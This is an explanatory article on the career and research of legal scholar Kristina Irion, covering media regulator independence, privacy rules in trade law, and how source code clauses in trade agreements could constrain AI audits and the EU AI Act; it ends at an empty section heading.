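# Kristina Irion: career and research on data, trade law and AI regulation

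## Who is Kristina Irion, and what posts has she held?

Kristina Irion is a German-trained lawyer and Associate Professor at the Institute for Information Law (IViR), part of the University of Amsterdam's law school. She studies European Union law on data and digital technology, particularly what happens to that law when services and data cross borders. People who work on AI policy mostly know her for arguing that trade agreements which protect software source code can obstruct the auditing of AI systems. She came to that argument after years of work on telecoms networks, media regulators and personal data.

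Some terms recur throughout her work. Information law governs who may collect, publish, use or withhold information, and includes privacy and media regulation and parts of copyright and telecoms law. A trade agreement is a treaty in which states promise to open their markets to each other and to avoid measures that hold back foreign goods or services. The World Trade Organization (WTO), an intergovernmental body in Geneva with more than 160 members, administers the worldwide trade agreements and gives members a procedure for disputes over them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the EU law on the use of personal data and its transfer abroad. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems and models according to their risk.

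### Education and career

Irion earned her doctorate at Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg in Germany. Her thesis, published in 2005, dealt with wholesale access to electronic communications networks under the competition law of the European Community, the forerunner of today's EU. Wholesale access means that a network's owner lets rivals sell their own services over it, which competition law can sometimes force the owner to do. She also earned a master's at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, specialising in telecommunications and IT law.

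Before 2007, she held part-time jobs as counsel at Berlin's data protection authority and as senior regulatory counsel for a German mobile phone operator, according to *Kristina Irion*, a biography from about 2011 on the site of Analitika, a research centre in Sarajevo. She was also a trainee at the European Commission in Brussels and a visiting fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group in Washington.

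In 2007 she joined Central European University (CEU), then in Budapest. According to the same biography, she was an Assistant Professor there in the Department of Public Policy (later the School of Public Policy) and research director for public policy at CEU's Center for Media and Communication Studies. She later became an Associate Professor at the School.

Her move to Amsterdam took several years, which is why online biographies give different titles for her. She went to IViR on a Marie Curie fellowship, an EU grant that pays researchers to work in another country, for a project on cloud computing and personal records. By March 2014 she was affiliated with both CEU and Amsterdam, according to the conclusions of a conference in Tirana, *Indicators for Independence of Media Regulatory Bodies* (2014). EPIC's *Kristina Irion*, written during the fellowship years, describes her as on research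 leave from CEU. Her CEU post ended in 2017, according to her current IViR staff profile, *Dr. K. Irion*. Amsterdam University Press' *Kristina Irion*, her publisher's biography for a 2018 book, still lists her CEU title alongside Senior Researcher at IViR, so it was probably written a little before the book came out.

Silicon Flatirons' *Kristina Irion*, written after 2017 for an American technology policy centre, lists her as an Assistant Professor at Amsterdam. EU Cyber Direct's later *Kristina Irion* lists her as an Associate Professor and as founder of the Academic Excellence Track at Amsterdam Law School. None of the biographies gives the year of her promotion.

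She still directs that track. According to her IViR profile, she also chairs the law school's Committee for Ethics and Scientific Integrity and is Head of Studies for law in PPLE, a bachelor's programme that combines law with politics, psychology and economics. She teaches in two master's programmes, in technology governance and information law, and gives guest lectures at the University of Lucerne. She sits on the governing board of the Amsterdam Center of European Research. Outside the university, she is on the advisory boards of EPIC and the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, the steering committee of the Data Protection Scholars Network, and the scientific committee of CPDP.ai, a data protection conference series. Several of these are privacy organisations that take positions in public debate, which is relevant when reading her policy studies.

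### Measuring whether a media regulator is independent

At CEU, Irion began studying how to tell whether a media regulator is independent, a question she has returned to ever since. Media regulators typically license broadcasters and punish those that break the rules, so a government that controls one can put pressure on the media without passing a censorship law. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, a law on television and video services that each member state must write into national law, referred to "independent regulatory bodies" but did not define independence.

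The Commission asked for a study of the matter in 2009. A consortium led by the Hans-Bredow-Institut, a media research institute in Hamburg, carried it out and delivered the final report in February 2011. The study, known as INDIREG (from "indicators" and "regulatory"), covered 43 countries. Wolfgang Schulz of the institute led it. CEU's media centre was a partner, and Analitika calls Irion the study's key public policy expert. The institute's announcement presents the study against the background of the 2010 quarrel over Hungary's media law (Hans-Bredow-Institut, 2011). The Commission's request came earlier, so the quarrel made the study topical but can hardly have caused it. Schulz's team found few loopholes in most national laws, but concluded that a situation like Hungary's could arise elsewhere, since a large enough majority can fill a regulator's key posts with its own people.

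*Measuring independence* (Irion and Ledger, 2013) explains how the study's "ranking tool" works. Michele Ledger worked at Cullen International, another partner in the consortium. Earlier researchers had mostly counted legal safeguards, because statutes are easy to look up, while pressure on officials tends to be informal and leaves little evidence. INDIREG scores law and practice separately, as "formal" and "de facto" independence. The tool estimates the risk that outsiders will influence the regulator, because its designers thought they could rank that risk more objectively than independence itself.

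The tool has 42 questions about the law and 36 about practice, spread over five dimensions:

- status and powers
- financial autonomy
- autonomy of decision-makers
- knowledge
- accountability and transparency

One question about the law concerns the dismissal of the chair or board members, with five possible answers ranging from no dismissal to dismissal on grounds the law does not list. The matching question about practice is whether any board member has lost their post on non-objective grounds in the last five years.

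Every answer has a value between 0, for a likely risk of influence, and 1, for a strong safeguard. The tool multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and divides by the highest total the regulator could have reached:

score of a dimension = Σ(wᵢ × aᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here aᵢ is the value of the answer to question i, and wᵢ is the weight of that question. Questions that do not apply are left out of both sums. If a dimension had only two questions, with weights 3 and 1, and a regulator scored 0 on the first and 1 on the second, its score would be one quarter, although it has one of the two safeguards. The five scores then go onto a spider chart, with one outline for the law and another for practice, and the gaps between the outlines show where the two differ.

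Irion and Ledger acknowledge weaknesses in the method. The weights reflect the study team's judgement, and users cannot change them. Some questions, such as whether the regulator treats all companies even-handedly, call for an opinion, so two people may well produce different charts of the same authority. Irion and Ledger therefore recommend using a panel of experts with different interests. Unlike the first four dimensions, the fifth measures whether the regulator answers properly to parliament, the courts and the public, so a full web is a sign of good design more generally, not just independence.

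In 2018 the EU revised the directive to require member states to have media regulators that are legally distinct from the government and functionally independent of it. IViR counts INDIREG among the studies that "helped to catalyze real policy shifts". Irion, Delinavelli and colleagues (2019) make a similar assessment in *The independence of media regulatory authorities in Europe*, adding that INDIREG is the most cited source in a report on independence by the EU regulators' own network. These assessments come from Irion and her institute, and other political developments between 2011 and 2018 may also have shaped the revision. The 2019 volume also reports that when the Commission paid for an update covering 34 countries in 2015, the researchers collected new data on the law but did not use the INDIREG questionnaire, and that the Italian regulator did not share its self-assessment. The idea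 of separating law from practice seems to have been taken up more widely than the tool itself.

### Albania, Serbia and the limits of foreign help

Irion led or co-wrote two full applications of the method, both for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more member countries. The first was in Albania, where the Speaker of parliament, Ilir Meta, asked in April 2014 for an assessment of the country's new Audiovisual Media Authority. Irion, Ledger and colleagues (2014), in *The Independence and Functioning of the Audiovisual Media Authority of Albania*, reviewed the law and the authority's record and held 17 interviews in Tirana. They found that the authority's legal status and powers were largely adequate, but that its board did badly in both law and practice. A 2013 statute had made party politics part of the board's appointments, and the board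 was not fully operational at the time of the study.

The team advised parliament to choose members on professional merit and let the authority decide its own internal organisation. It advised the authority to have staff report threats officially, and even to change the name outside its main entrance to mark the break with its predecessor. Meta, the Speaker, who had asked for the study, praised it as "impartial and professional", according to the Albanian broadcaster Top Channel's *CoE recommendations for AMA* (2014), but his praise did not commit parliament to following the advice.

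The Serbian regulator, REM, requested its own examination. Irion, Ledger and colleagues (2017), in *The Independence and Functioning of the Regulatory Authority for Electronic Media*, found nearly the reverse of the Albanian pattern. The procedure for appointing REM's council was best practice on paper, but nominations ran late or broke off on procedural grounds. REM was also working with an outdated budget plan because parliament had not approved a new one. It could not impose fines, and it made too little use of its strongest sanction, a temporary ban on a programme. It had fallen back on following the letter of the law, and many people in the Serbian media did not regard it as an authority. Counting legal safeguards would not have revealed most of this, so the Serbian case is probably the best argument for the INDIREG approach.

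It is weaker evidence that such reports have influence. Reform of REM later became part of Serbia's 2024 Reform Agenda. Transparency Serbia's *REMFORMA U ĆORSOKAKU* (roughly, "REM reform at a dead end") describes how the reform stalled, first through open violation of the law and then attempts to get round it.

By then, Irion had helped to write and edit a more general account of why this happens, *Media Constrained by Context* (Jusić and Irion, 2018), with the media scholar Tarik Jusić. It compares the results of twenty years of foreign aid to the media in Albania, Bosnia-Herzegovina, Kosovo, Macedonia and Serbia. All five countries had adopted media institutions on European models, partly to meet the conditions for joining the EU. The book concludes that local conditions tightly limited what the aid could achieve, and that more aid did not necessarily bring better results. This conclusion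 is a little at odds with the Albanian and Serbian studies, which are themselves a kind of foreign assistance and end in long lists of recommendations.

### Media law work up to 2026

After the 2018 directive, Irion began a project with Ledger and Sara Svensson of CEU to update the method. The Dutch Foundation for Democracy and Media funded the project, titled *How independent are you really?*. As a stopgap, the 2019 volume, which has reports on nine countries, included a table matching each requirement of the new directive to the corresponding part of the INDIREG questionnaire.

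She returned to the subject in March 2026 with a study for a Council of Europe committee that is preparing guidance on media regulators in the age of online platforms. Irion and Ó Fathaigh (2026), in *Background Study to Inform the Development of a Guidance Note*, hold that calling a regulator independent does not make it act independently. The Netherlands and Sweden give their regulators rather weak legal guarantees, yet those regulators are highly independent in practice. Such countries have a "culture of independence", in which politicians and officials leave the regulator alone even where the law would let them interfere. Hungary is the counter-example. In February 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it had breached EU law in a case over its Media Council's refusal to renew the licence of Klubrádió, an independent radio station.

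Platforms are also hard to regulate in practice because a regulator usually has jurisdiction only over companies established in its own country. Italy's authority cannot fine a platform based in another EU state, so it passes complaints on to its counterpart there, often the Irish one. It is also understaffed, with about 350 staff where the law provides for 460. Irion and Ó Fathaigh warn that if regulators are given new powers over platforms in a country where democracy is in decline, those powers may be used to curb free speech. That qualifies the older method, which counts broad powers in a regulator's favour, because a captured regulator with broad powers is worse than a weak one.

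In June 2026 Cambridge University Press published *The Cambridge Handbook of Media Law and Policy in Europe*, which Irion edited with Martin Senftleben, Tarlach McGonagle and Joost Poort. It covers disinformation, the effects of AI on news production, and threats to media freedom and the safety of journalists. Irion's publications include one of its chapters, *Big Tech's Differentiated Lobbying*, on how Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft tried to influence EU laws meant to strengthen news media against online platforms. All three companies set out to protect their business models and reputations, but Alphabet and Meta opposed new obligations, while Microsoft, which had less to lose from them, campaigned for stronger protection of the press.

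The evidence consists of the companies' own position papers and consultation responses, and letters to the Commission released through freedom of information requests. It excludes lobbying through trade associations and think tanks, which may be where much of the influence lies. Microsoft also helped fund the research project behind the handbook. The chapter discloses the donation and the guarantees of independence that came with it, but is still critical of Microsoft, arguing that the company could improve its image and raise its rivals' costs by siding with publishers.

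## What has she argued about personal data in trade agreements?

Before she turned to trade, Irion studied how the law treats people's diaries, letters and photographs when they keep them on a company's servers instead of at home. This was the subject of her Marie Curie fellowship in 2014 and 2015. *Your Digital Home is No Longer Your Castle* (Irion, 2015) deals with records that people neither publish nor share, such as those they used to keep on a home computer.

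Records such as diaries are strongly protected at home, almost by accident, because the law protects the home itself. In most countries the police need a warrant to search a home, as Hoepman and Koops (2020) point out. The same records may not have this protection when they are stored in the cloud. The clearest example is the American third-party doctrine, which holds that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in data they voluntarily hand to others, including cloud companies.

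The owner also gives up physical control and depends on terms of service that the provider wrote and an individual cannot negotiate. In *Governing Digital Information*, her final report on the fellowship, Irion concludes that these changes together weaken individuals' rights. Several branches of law each cover part of a cloud service, and the protection is uneven, with some gaps. Users expected full protection for their records but had only a vague idea of what the law gave them. Draft EU legislation at the time would have fixed some problems with the contracts, but it would not have given cloud records anything close to the legal protection a home has. These conclusions concern legal rights and do not show how often people's records are harmed.

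A cloud provider's servers may be abroad. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, which had let American companies receive personal data from the EU. Irion (2015), in *Cloud services made in Europe after Snowden and Schrems*, argued that the main alternatives, such as standard contracts, were still valid but just as useless against American surveillance. Large customers were already insisting on storage in Europe, and Dropbox and Twitter had announced that they would move all but their North American accounts to Ireland. Some commentators feared that such moves would break up the internet. Irion replied that they had confused cause and effect, and that companies were moving data because privacy protection was so unequal on the two sides of the Atlantic.

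### How a privacy rule becomes a trade dispute

EU law lets personal data go freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has found "adequate". To send data anywhere else, a company needs a safeguard such as a standard contract, or has to fit one of a few narrow exceptions. Without these rules, companies could escape EU data protection law by moving the data abroad. By contrast, under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the WTO treaty on cross-border services, a rule that puts one member's companies at a disadvantage against another's may be a breach, which the state then has to justify.

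In *Trade and Privacy* (2016), Irion, Svetlana Yakovleva and Marija Bartl assessed how WTO judges might treat the EU's rules on transferring personal data abroad. Yakovleva was a researcher at IViR, and Bartl taught contract law at Amsterdam. They mainly analysed the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive with a similar system for transfers. No government had yet brought a privacy case to the WTO, so they reasoned from disputes on other subjects, such as bananas and online gambling.

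In a hypothetical case, a German travel agency sends its customers' details to a booking company in country B, where privacy law is weak, and the German data protection authority stops the transfer. A rival booking company in country A, which has an adequacy decision, still receives such data. Country B's government complains to the WTO.

B can easily show that the GATS applies. In the gambling dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the treaty covers services delivered electronically, and the EU has made commitments on both travel agencies and computer reservation systems. The treaty's list of service sectors has no entry for personal data, which companies use in supplying almost every service on the list, so the EU cannot argue that it never opened personal data to trade.

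B then argues that the EU has broken the most-favoured-nation rule, which requires a WTO member to treat one member's services no less favourably than "like" services from any other country. Services are "like" if they compete with each other. The EU could reply that customers regard a service with strong privacy protection as a different product. That argument might succeed for business customers, who often demand storage in Europe. Irion and colleagues doubted that it would succeed in consumer markets, because consumers tend to say they value privacy but act as if they don't. The EU cannot rely on its good intentions at this stage, because the Appellate Body held in the bananas dispute that a measure's aims do not affect whether it discriminates.

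B's other claims are weaker. It could complain that booking companies inside the EU are better off than its own, but the GATS lets members of an economic union favour one another. It could also claim that the EU has closed its market, but that would probably fail as long as companies in B have some lawful way to receive data. A complete halt to transfers, however, might count as a quota of zero.

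If B wins on the most-favoured-nation rule, the EU has to rely on the general exceptions in Article XIV of the GATS, where it bears the burden of proof. The exception for privacy covers measures "necessary to secure compliance with laws or regulations" that are consistent with the GATS, so the EU must first name a law that the order helps to enforce. Naming the transfer rules would be unwise, since B is challenging them. Irion and colleagues suggest naming basic principles that bind domestic and foreign companies alike, such as people's right to see their data and the duty to keep it secure.

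The judges next decide whether the order is necessary. They weigh how much it helps to enforce those principles against how much trade it restricts, and B can defeat the order by pointing to a less restrictive measure that the EU could reasonably have used. Finally, the opening words of Article XIV forbid disguised restrictions on trade and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail. The United States lost the gambling case on this last test because one of its statutes appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

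The EU could lose on necessity in several ways. Companies had complied poorly with Safe Harbour, so B could argue that the transfer rules achieve little in practice. It could point to countries that protect data with lighter rules. It could also call the transfer rules redundant, because the GDPR already applies directly to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

The ban on arbitrary discrimination looks even harder to meet because of the EU's own conduct. The Commission gave the United States a special scheme, Safe Harbour, and was replacing it with another, Privacy Shield. Irion and colleagues thought the EU could hardly meet the ban if it had refused B a similar deal. The EU also examines other countries' surveillance laws before it lets data go there, yet it lets data move freely among its own member states, some of which intercept communications themselves.

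States have rarely won with these exceptions. The campaign group Public Citizen counted one success in 44 attempts up to August 2015, including cases under the parallel treaty on goods. Irion and colleagues treat the count only as an indicator, partly because some of the losing measures looked protectionist. If the EU lost, the GDPR would stay in force until the EU changed it, but B could eventually retaliate with trade measures.

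### The 2016 study and the Commission's model clauses

Four campaigning organisations commissioned the study: the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), European Digital Rights (EDRi), the Center for Digital Democracy and the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD). Besides the GATS, it covers the EU's agreement with Canada and two agreements then under negotiation, one with the United States and one on services among a group of WTO members. These largely repeated the GATS obligations and exceptions, so they carried the same risk, and new promises of free data flows would have increased it.

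The study is more measured than its sponsors' publicity. It rates several of the EU's internal safeguards as strong and finds a "residual legal risk" under the exceptions, whereas BEUC's *EU data protection rights at risk through trade agreements, new study shows* (2016) states that the EU "does not sufficiently safeguard" its citizens' data in trade agreements.

Its main recommendation, out of nine, is that new trade agreements should exempt EU data protection law completely, without requiring that law to be consistent with the rest of the agreement. It also recommends that, until the EU obtains this exemption, it make no new promises on data flows unless they refer to privacy law. Irion and her colleagues also recommend that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises EU institutions on data protection, give opinions on the texts of trade agreements. They want the Commission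 to publish its legal reasons for believing that the exceptions would protect EU law, and to follow set procedures when it decides which countries have adequate data protection.

In early 2018 the Commission adopted model clauses for its trade negotiations. They prohibit certain restrictions on data flows, such as requiring companies to use local servers, but let each party adopt the privacy safeguards it considers appropriate, including rules on transfers. Under an agreement with these clauses, country B could not ask judges whether the German order was necessary. The clauses come very close to the study's main recommendation. But B could still sue under the GATS, as before, because an exemption in a new agreement covers only claims under that agreement.

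IViR credits the study with having "left a positive mark on EU's external trade policy". The timing fits, but the documented influence is more modest. The study's main recommendation repeats, with credit, a formula from a European Parliament resolution of February 2016, five months before the study was published. Irion did present the findings at a panel in the Parliament in October 2016, according to IViR's list of her publications. Campaigners also kept up the pressure, and TACD's *It is high time to rethink digital trade policies to fully preserve people's fundamental rights* lists TACD's own February 2018 statement welcoming the Commission's decision. The study probably strengthened a position that the Parliament and the campaigners already held, but the public record does not show whether it changed anyone's mind at the Commission.

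### Should trade law govern privacy at all?

The EU later included this approach in its proposal for WTO talks on electronic commerce. In *Toward Compatibility of the EU Trade Policy with the General Data Protection Regulation* (2020), Yakovleva and Irion argued that the EU should not bargain this position away, because its own legal order depends on it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes data protection a right, so limits on data protection have to be justified, whereas trade law requires justification for limits on trade. If the EU accepted the ordinary trade test, a treaty could oblige it to allow transfers that its own Court forbids. Yakovleva and Irion discussed the same conflict at greater length in *Pitching trade against privacy* (2020). In *Panta Rhei* (2021), Irion added that human rights protection still depends heavily on domestic law, even though data crosses borders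 easily. If that is right, a trade commitment that weakens domestic law also weakens people's main protection.

Two American law professors, Anupam Chander and Paul Schwartz, start from the same conflict and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Privacy and/or Trade* (2023), they argue that countries apply the test for permitting data transfers so unevenly that they endanger both the data flows on which trade relies and the promise of a global internet open to companies from poorer countries. They say the present arrangements harm small and medium-sized companies and benefit large ones. They propose a Global Agreement on Privacy, with standards written by privacy experts and enforced through the trade system. In *The Trade Origins of Privacy Law* (2024), Chander compares privacy with food safety. He argues that trade law has not stopped countries from protecting their people's health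 while importing food, and that it can help expose protectionism disguised as privacy.

Irion, Margot Kaminski (a privacy scholar at the University of Colorado) and Yakovleva replied in *Privacy Peg, Trade Hole* (2023) that data privacy still does not belong in trade law. Chander and Schwartz had already answered the objection that trade negotiators would write the privacy standards. Enforcement is the harder problem. The 2016 study had noted that WTO judges are reluctant to apply law from outside the WTO and do not have to follow the EU Court's reading of EU law, so they could still apply good standards badly.

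However, Irion's own earlier work partly supports Chander and Schwartz on consistency. The 2016 study rated the Commission's uneven treatment of other countries as a strong risk, and a duty of equal treatment under trade law would press the Commission to correct it. Irion proposed that the Commission reform its own procedures, but this relies on the Commission to discipline itself. The debate has continued, and *Cross-border flow of personal data (digital trade) ought to have data protection* responds to the three authors' criticisms of Chander and Schwartz and supports their position.

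Business groups want binding rules because companies need to know they can move data before they invest in serving a foreign market. In January 2021 a coalition led by the software association BSA and the International Chamber of Commerce urged governments to make WTO commitments on data flows, as Stolton (2021) reported in *EU Artificial Intelligence regulation at risk in WTO e-commerce deal, study says*. *Correcting the Record* (2024), by the American technology industry association CCIA, puts US exports of digitally enabled services at $626 billion in 2022, with a surplus of $256 billion, and warns that foreign barriers threaten this trade. The figures don't measure how much of the trade would disappear without binding rules, and the surplus grew while the EU's transfer restrictions were in force.

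### Recent EU agreements

The EU has since accepted wording that protects privacy less than its 2018 model. The 2024 text of the WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce lets a party restrict transfers of personal data to protect privacy, provided that its law offers instruments for transferring the data under generally applicable conditions. The 2016 study had recommended an exception without conditions. Still, the GDPR already has such instruments, including standard contracts, and the clause does not require the EU to prove necessity. The industry regards the clause as a real protection. CCIA's *Implications of the Privacy Exception in the WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2024) calls the exception "highly problematic" because governments could use it to restrict data flows.

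EDRi, one of the 2016 study's sponsors, has the opposite worry about the EU's first stand-alone digital trade agreements, with Singapore and South Korea. Domínguez de Olazábal (2025), in *Digital Trade Agreements*, written for EDRi before the Singapore agreement was ratified, objects that it promises data flows to a country without an adequacy decision, and with safeguards that are too vague. The paper asks the EU to restore the exact wording of the 2018 clauses and to keep privacy out of trade tribunals and their balancing tests. (Both requests follow the line of the 2016 study. The paper also attacks the agreements' limits on government access to source code.)

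EDRi's *Digital trade* (2025) goes further and warns that the EU could lose its ability to stop transfers to Singapore, where public authorities are exempt from data protection law. This overstates the legal effect because, according to the 2016 analysis, an adverse trade ruling does not by itself change EU law. The EU could keep blocking transfers if it accepted the consequences.

In March 2025 the EDPS issued an opinion on the Singapore agreement that, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, shares some of EDRi's concerns about the data flow provisions. It had earlier criticised the EU's data flow deal with Japan, which entered into force in July 2024. The EDPS now gives the kind of advice Irion and colleagues wanted in 2016, but this did not stop the Commission from agreeing similar terms again. The Commission has done less about their request for published legal reasoning. In April 2025 Domínguez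 de Olazábal complained that the Commission still had not clearly explained how its digital trade commitments fit with EU law. She also wanted the new Singapore agreement to override an implicit commitment on data flows in the older EU–Singapore free trade agreement, because Singapore could otherwise still rely on the earlier text.

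## Why does she say that trade rules on source code limit AI regulation?

Since 2021, Irion has argued that trade rules on source code can obstruct AI audits. EDRi has made a similar complaint about the Singapore agreement. Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer translates into instructions it can run. With some exceptions, a source code clause in a trade agreement bars each government from requiring access to, or transfer of, the source code of software owned by people or companies from the other country.

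The clause has a reasonable purpose. It is meant to stop governments from requiring foreign companies to hand over valuable technical information in return for market access, as some do. That information may then reach a local rival. Trade negotiators call this forced technology transfer, and China is the usual example. Irion (2022) does not defend the practice in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, but she points out that the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States put the clause into their agreements although nobody accuses them of forcing such transfers. They regard the wording as a "gold standard" that will help them in later negotiations with other countries.

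She had come to the subject through a 2020 study of AI and EU trade policy for the Dutch government. She later cited the study for the view that the GATS already covers digital services that use AI.

### Three versions of the clause

The wording of the source code rules varies a good deal across trade agreements, for example among the Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP), the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), and the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement.

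| Agreement | Software it covers | When a government may still demand the code |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP (2018) | Mass-market software only, and not software for critical infrastructure | No exception for regulators, though a government may require changes to the code so that it complies with the law |
| USMCA (2018) | All software, and any algorithm expressed in its source code | A regulator or court may demand it for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
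| EU–UK (2020) | All software | Courts, tribunals and competition authorities may demand it, as may regulators that enforce laws on the public safety of users online |

The CPTPP and the USMCA forbid governments from demanding source code as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of software. The EU–UK agreement forbids governments from demanding it at all, whether or not it is a condition of doing business. All three agreements also have general exceptions like those in the GATS.

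### From an audit law to a trade dispute

In a white-box audit of an AI system, the auditor reads the source code. American academics did this in the Volkswagen emissions scandal and found the code responsible for the cheating. In a black-box audit, the auditor feeds the system inputs and studies the outputs, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data. In *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*, a study commissioned by the German consumer federation vzbv, Irion (2021) concluded that a law requiring either kind of audit violates the clause, so the government has to justify it.

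Suppose the EU required every credit-scoring system that lenders use to have an audit interface. Independent auditors could submit made-up loan applications and see whether two applicants who differ only in sex get different scores. A British company owns one of these systems, and the UK government takes up its case under the EU–UK agreement. (The company could not normally sue under the clause itself.)

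The UK would have to show that the scoring algorithm is "source code of software". None of the agreements defines the term, so a trade panel would look for its ordinary meaning. Irion starts from the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines source code as "a program in a source language". A traditional scorecard, in which a programmer has written a rule that deducts fifty points for each missed payment, clearly fits. She argues that machine-learning algorithms fit too, because developers also express them in source code, and because visual languages and machine-generated code are the latest kinds of programming language. Her argument is convincing for the code that builds and trains a model, but less so for the weights the model learns, because these are a large set of numbers and not a program in any ordinary sense.

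The argument about interfaces is weaker. Irion points out that APIs are also written in source code, and infers that the clause protects them from access required by governments. But the credit-scoring law only lets auditors use the interface, which does not show them the code behind it. Irion herself says this kind of testing does not require access to "an algorithm's source code as such". Her argument is stronger for a law that prescribes a standard interface, because a company might then have to disclose some of the interface's own code. Even then, the CPTPP distinguishes a duty to change code from a duty to reveal it.

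If a panel found a breach, the EU would turn to the exceptions in the clause itself. The phrase "public safety with regard to users online" hardly covers unfair loan decisions. The USMCA wording would let a regulator demand the code of one lender's system during an investigation, but it would not cover a permanent interface for all lenders. Irion reads both texts as applying only to individual cases after something has gone wrong. They also name only public bodies, which leaves out independent auditors, journalists and academics.

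The EU could still rely on the general exceptions, but it would have to prove, as in a privacy dispute, that its law was necessary. The UK could reply that reviewing lenders' documents or investigating individual complaints would be enough. Irion thinks that rules confined to high-risk systems would be easier to defend than broad ones, and that the lack of international standards for governing algorithms makes any defence riskier. Since lending is a financial service, the EU might also try the agreement's exception for prudential regulation, but that exception exists mainly to keep the financial system sound.

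So the clause would not rule out the credit-scoring law, and the EU might well win a dispute over it. Irion is more persuasive when she argues that the clause opens the law to challenge in the first place. Unlike the GATS rules against discrimination and closed markets, the clause applies to a demand for code even if the law treats every lender alike.

No trade panel appears to have ruled on a source code clause, and neither Irion nor her critics cite such a ruling. Her reading is therefore a prediction of how a panel might rule.

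### What she proposed, and the objections

Irion gave the Commission two options in 2021. It could drop the clause until it had explained how the clause affects EU digital policy. Or it could keep a narrower clause that either covered only forced transfers for dishonest commercial practices or exempted measures on algorithmic accountability.

She thought the EU could do without the clause because other law already protects code. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect programs by copyright, and code can also qualify as a trade secret. The clause goes further than either, since it covers even routine code that contains no secrets. These laws mainly protect a company against copying and unfair use, while the clause bars governments from asking for the code. Copyright and trade secret law may give a company little protection in a country where it cannot rely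 on the courts.

Her funding came through advocacy groups. Vzbv campaigns for consumers, and the 2022 paper discloses a $5,000 grant managed by Public Citizen, which opposes many digital trade rules. This doesn't affect the legal reasoning, which anyone can check against the treaty texts.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at Bristol, made the most specific legal objection. Irion had written that laws mandating conformity assessments (checks that a product meets legal requirements), certification schemes or standard APIs would be inconsistent with the clause. Sanchez-Graells calls this "debatable" in *Protecting procurement's AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements?*. He thinks the exceptions allow a less restrictive reading, particularly where they let regulators examine code, although much depends on which bodies count as regulators and how a country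 organises its checks. His reading would help the credit-scoring law most under the USMCA, where "inspection" and "examination" could cover routine checks if a panel did not read "specific" too strictly.

He also stresses that the treaties allow a government buying AI for its own use to make access to the code a term of the contract. The EU's agreements expressly permit this. If Irion's stricter reading prevailed, he expects procurement would become an even more important way for governments to see code in advance. Such contracts would not help people who apply to private lenders.

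Industry defends the clause by pointing to what might happen without it. An industry witness warned a House of Lords inquiry in 2024 about governments "asking for intellectual property in exchange for market access". *Digital Trade Rulez*, an issue of Sam Lowe's trade newsletter Most Favoured Nation, notes that digital trade rules mostly commit countries to keep their current policies, which guards against a future government changing them. That is a fair answer to Irion's point about Japan and the UK. The clause also matters for countries that might join later, such as China, which applied to join the CPTPP in 2021 and would have to accept the clause as a member.

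### Source code in the AI Act

Irion presented her study to members of the European Parliament and the Commission on 26 January 2021, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021). The Commission was then drafting the AI Act. Two years later, evidence emerged that a source code clause had affected the draft.

Luca Bertuzzi reported it for the news site Euractiv. According to Bertuzzi (2023), in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, Irion obtained internal Commission papers through a freedom of information request. They show DG Trade, the department that negotiates trade agreements, asking the digital policy department to bring the draft into line with the EU–UK agreement. As Most Favoured Nation quotes the report, a note of 9 April 2021 asked for three changes:

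- Independent auditors and market surveillance authorities (the public bodies that check products on sale) should no longer get "full" access to source code.
- They should get access only to assess whether a high-risk system complies with the Act.
- They should have to keep the code confidential.

All three went into the proposal that the Commission published later that month.

This is the best evidence for Irion's argument, because the clause influenced a law without any dispute or ruling. But the effect was modest. DG Trade did not ask its colleagues to remove access to source code, and confidentiality and a stated purpose are sensible conditions even without the clause.

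Part of Irion's correspondence with DG Trade is public. In *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs* (2022), she asks for legal assessments of whether the clause is compatible with EU law. The request was partially successful, but the public exchange does not show whether it yielded the papers that Bertuzzi described.

A non-governmental organisation separately asked for DG Trade's papers on the AI Act in April 2023. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access* (2024) recounts that the Commission withheld all or part of four documents, arguing that their release could weaken its position in trade talks. The Commission released more of them after the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. In November 2024 the Ombudsman closed the case as settled and accepted that the Commission could withhold the rest.

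The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 restricts access to source code more than the proposal did. Under the proposal, an authority could see the source code of a high-risk system on a reasoned request if this was necessary to assess compliance. Article 74 of the adopted Act adds that the authority must first have exhausted testing and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Independent assessment bodies lost their express right to source code and may instead, as a last resort, examine the trained model and its parameters. These changes came during the legislative negotiations, and DG Trade's note from April 2021 does not explain them.

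Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the Act, so a public authority can read a scoring system's code, but only after other methods have failed. The Act also lets authorities use APIs, where appropriate, to examine documentation and training data.

The AI Act still lets the Commission request source code when it evaluates general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. In March 2026, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on draft enforcement rules that would let the Commission inspect source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, also gives vetted researchers access to platform data, a measure Irion had listed as at risk from the clause. If trade rules have limited EU law here, they have done so mainly by affecting how particular provisions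 were drafted.

### The clause since 2023

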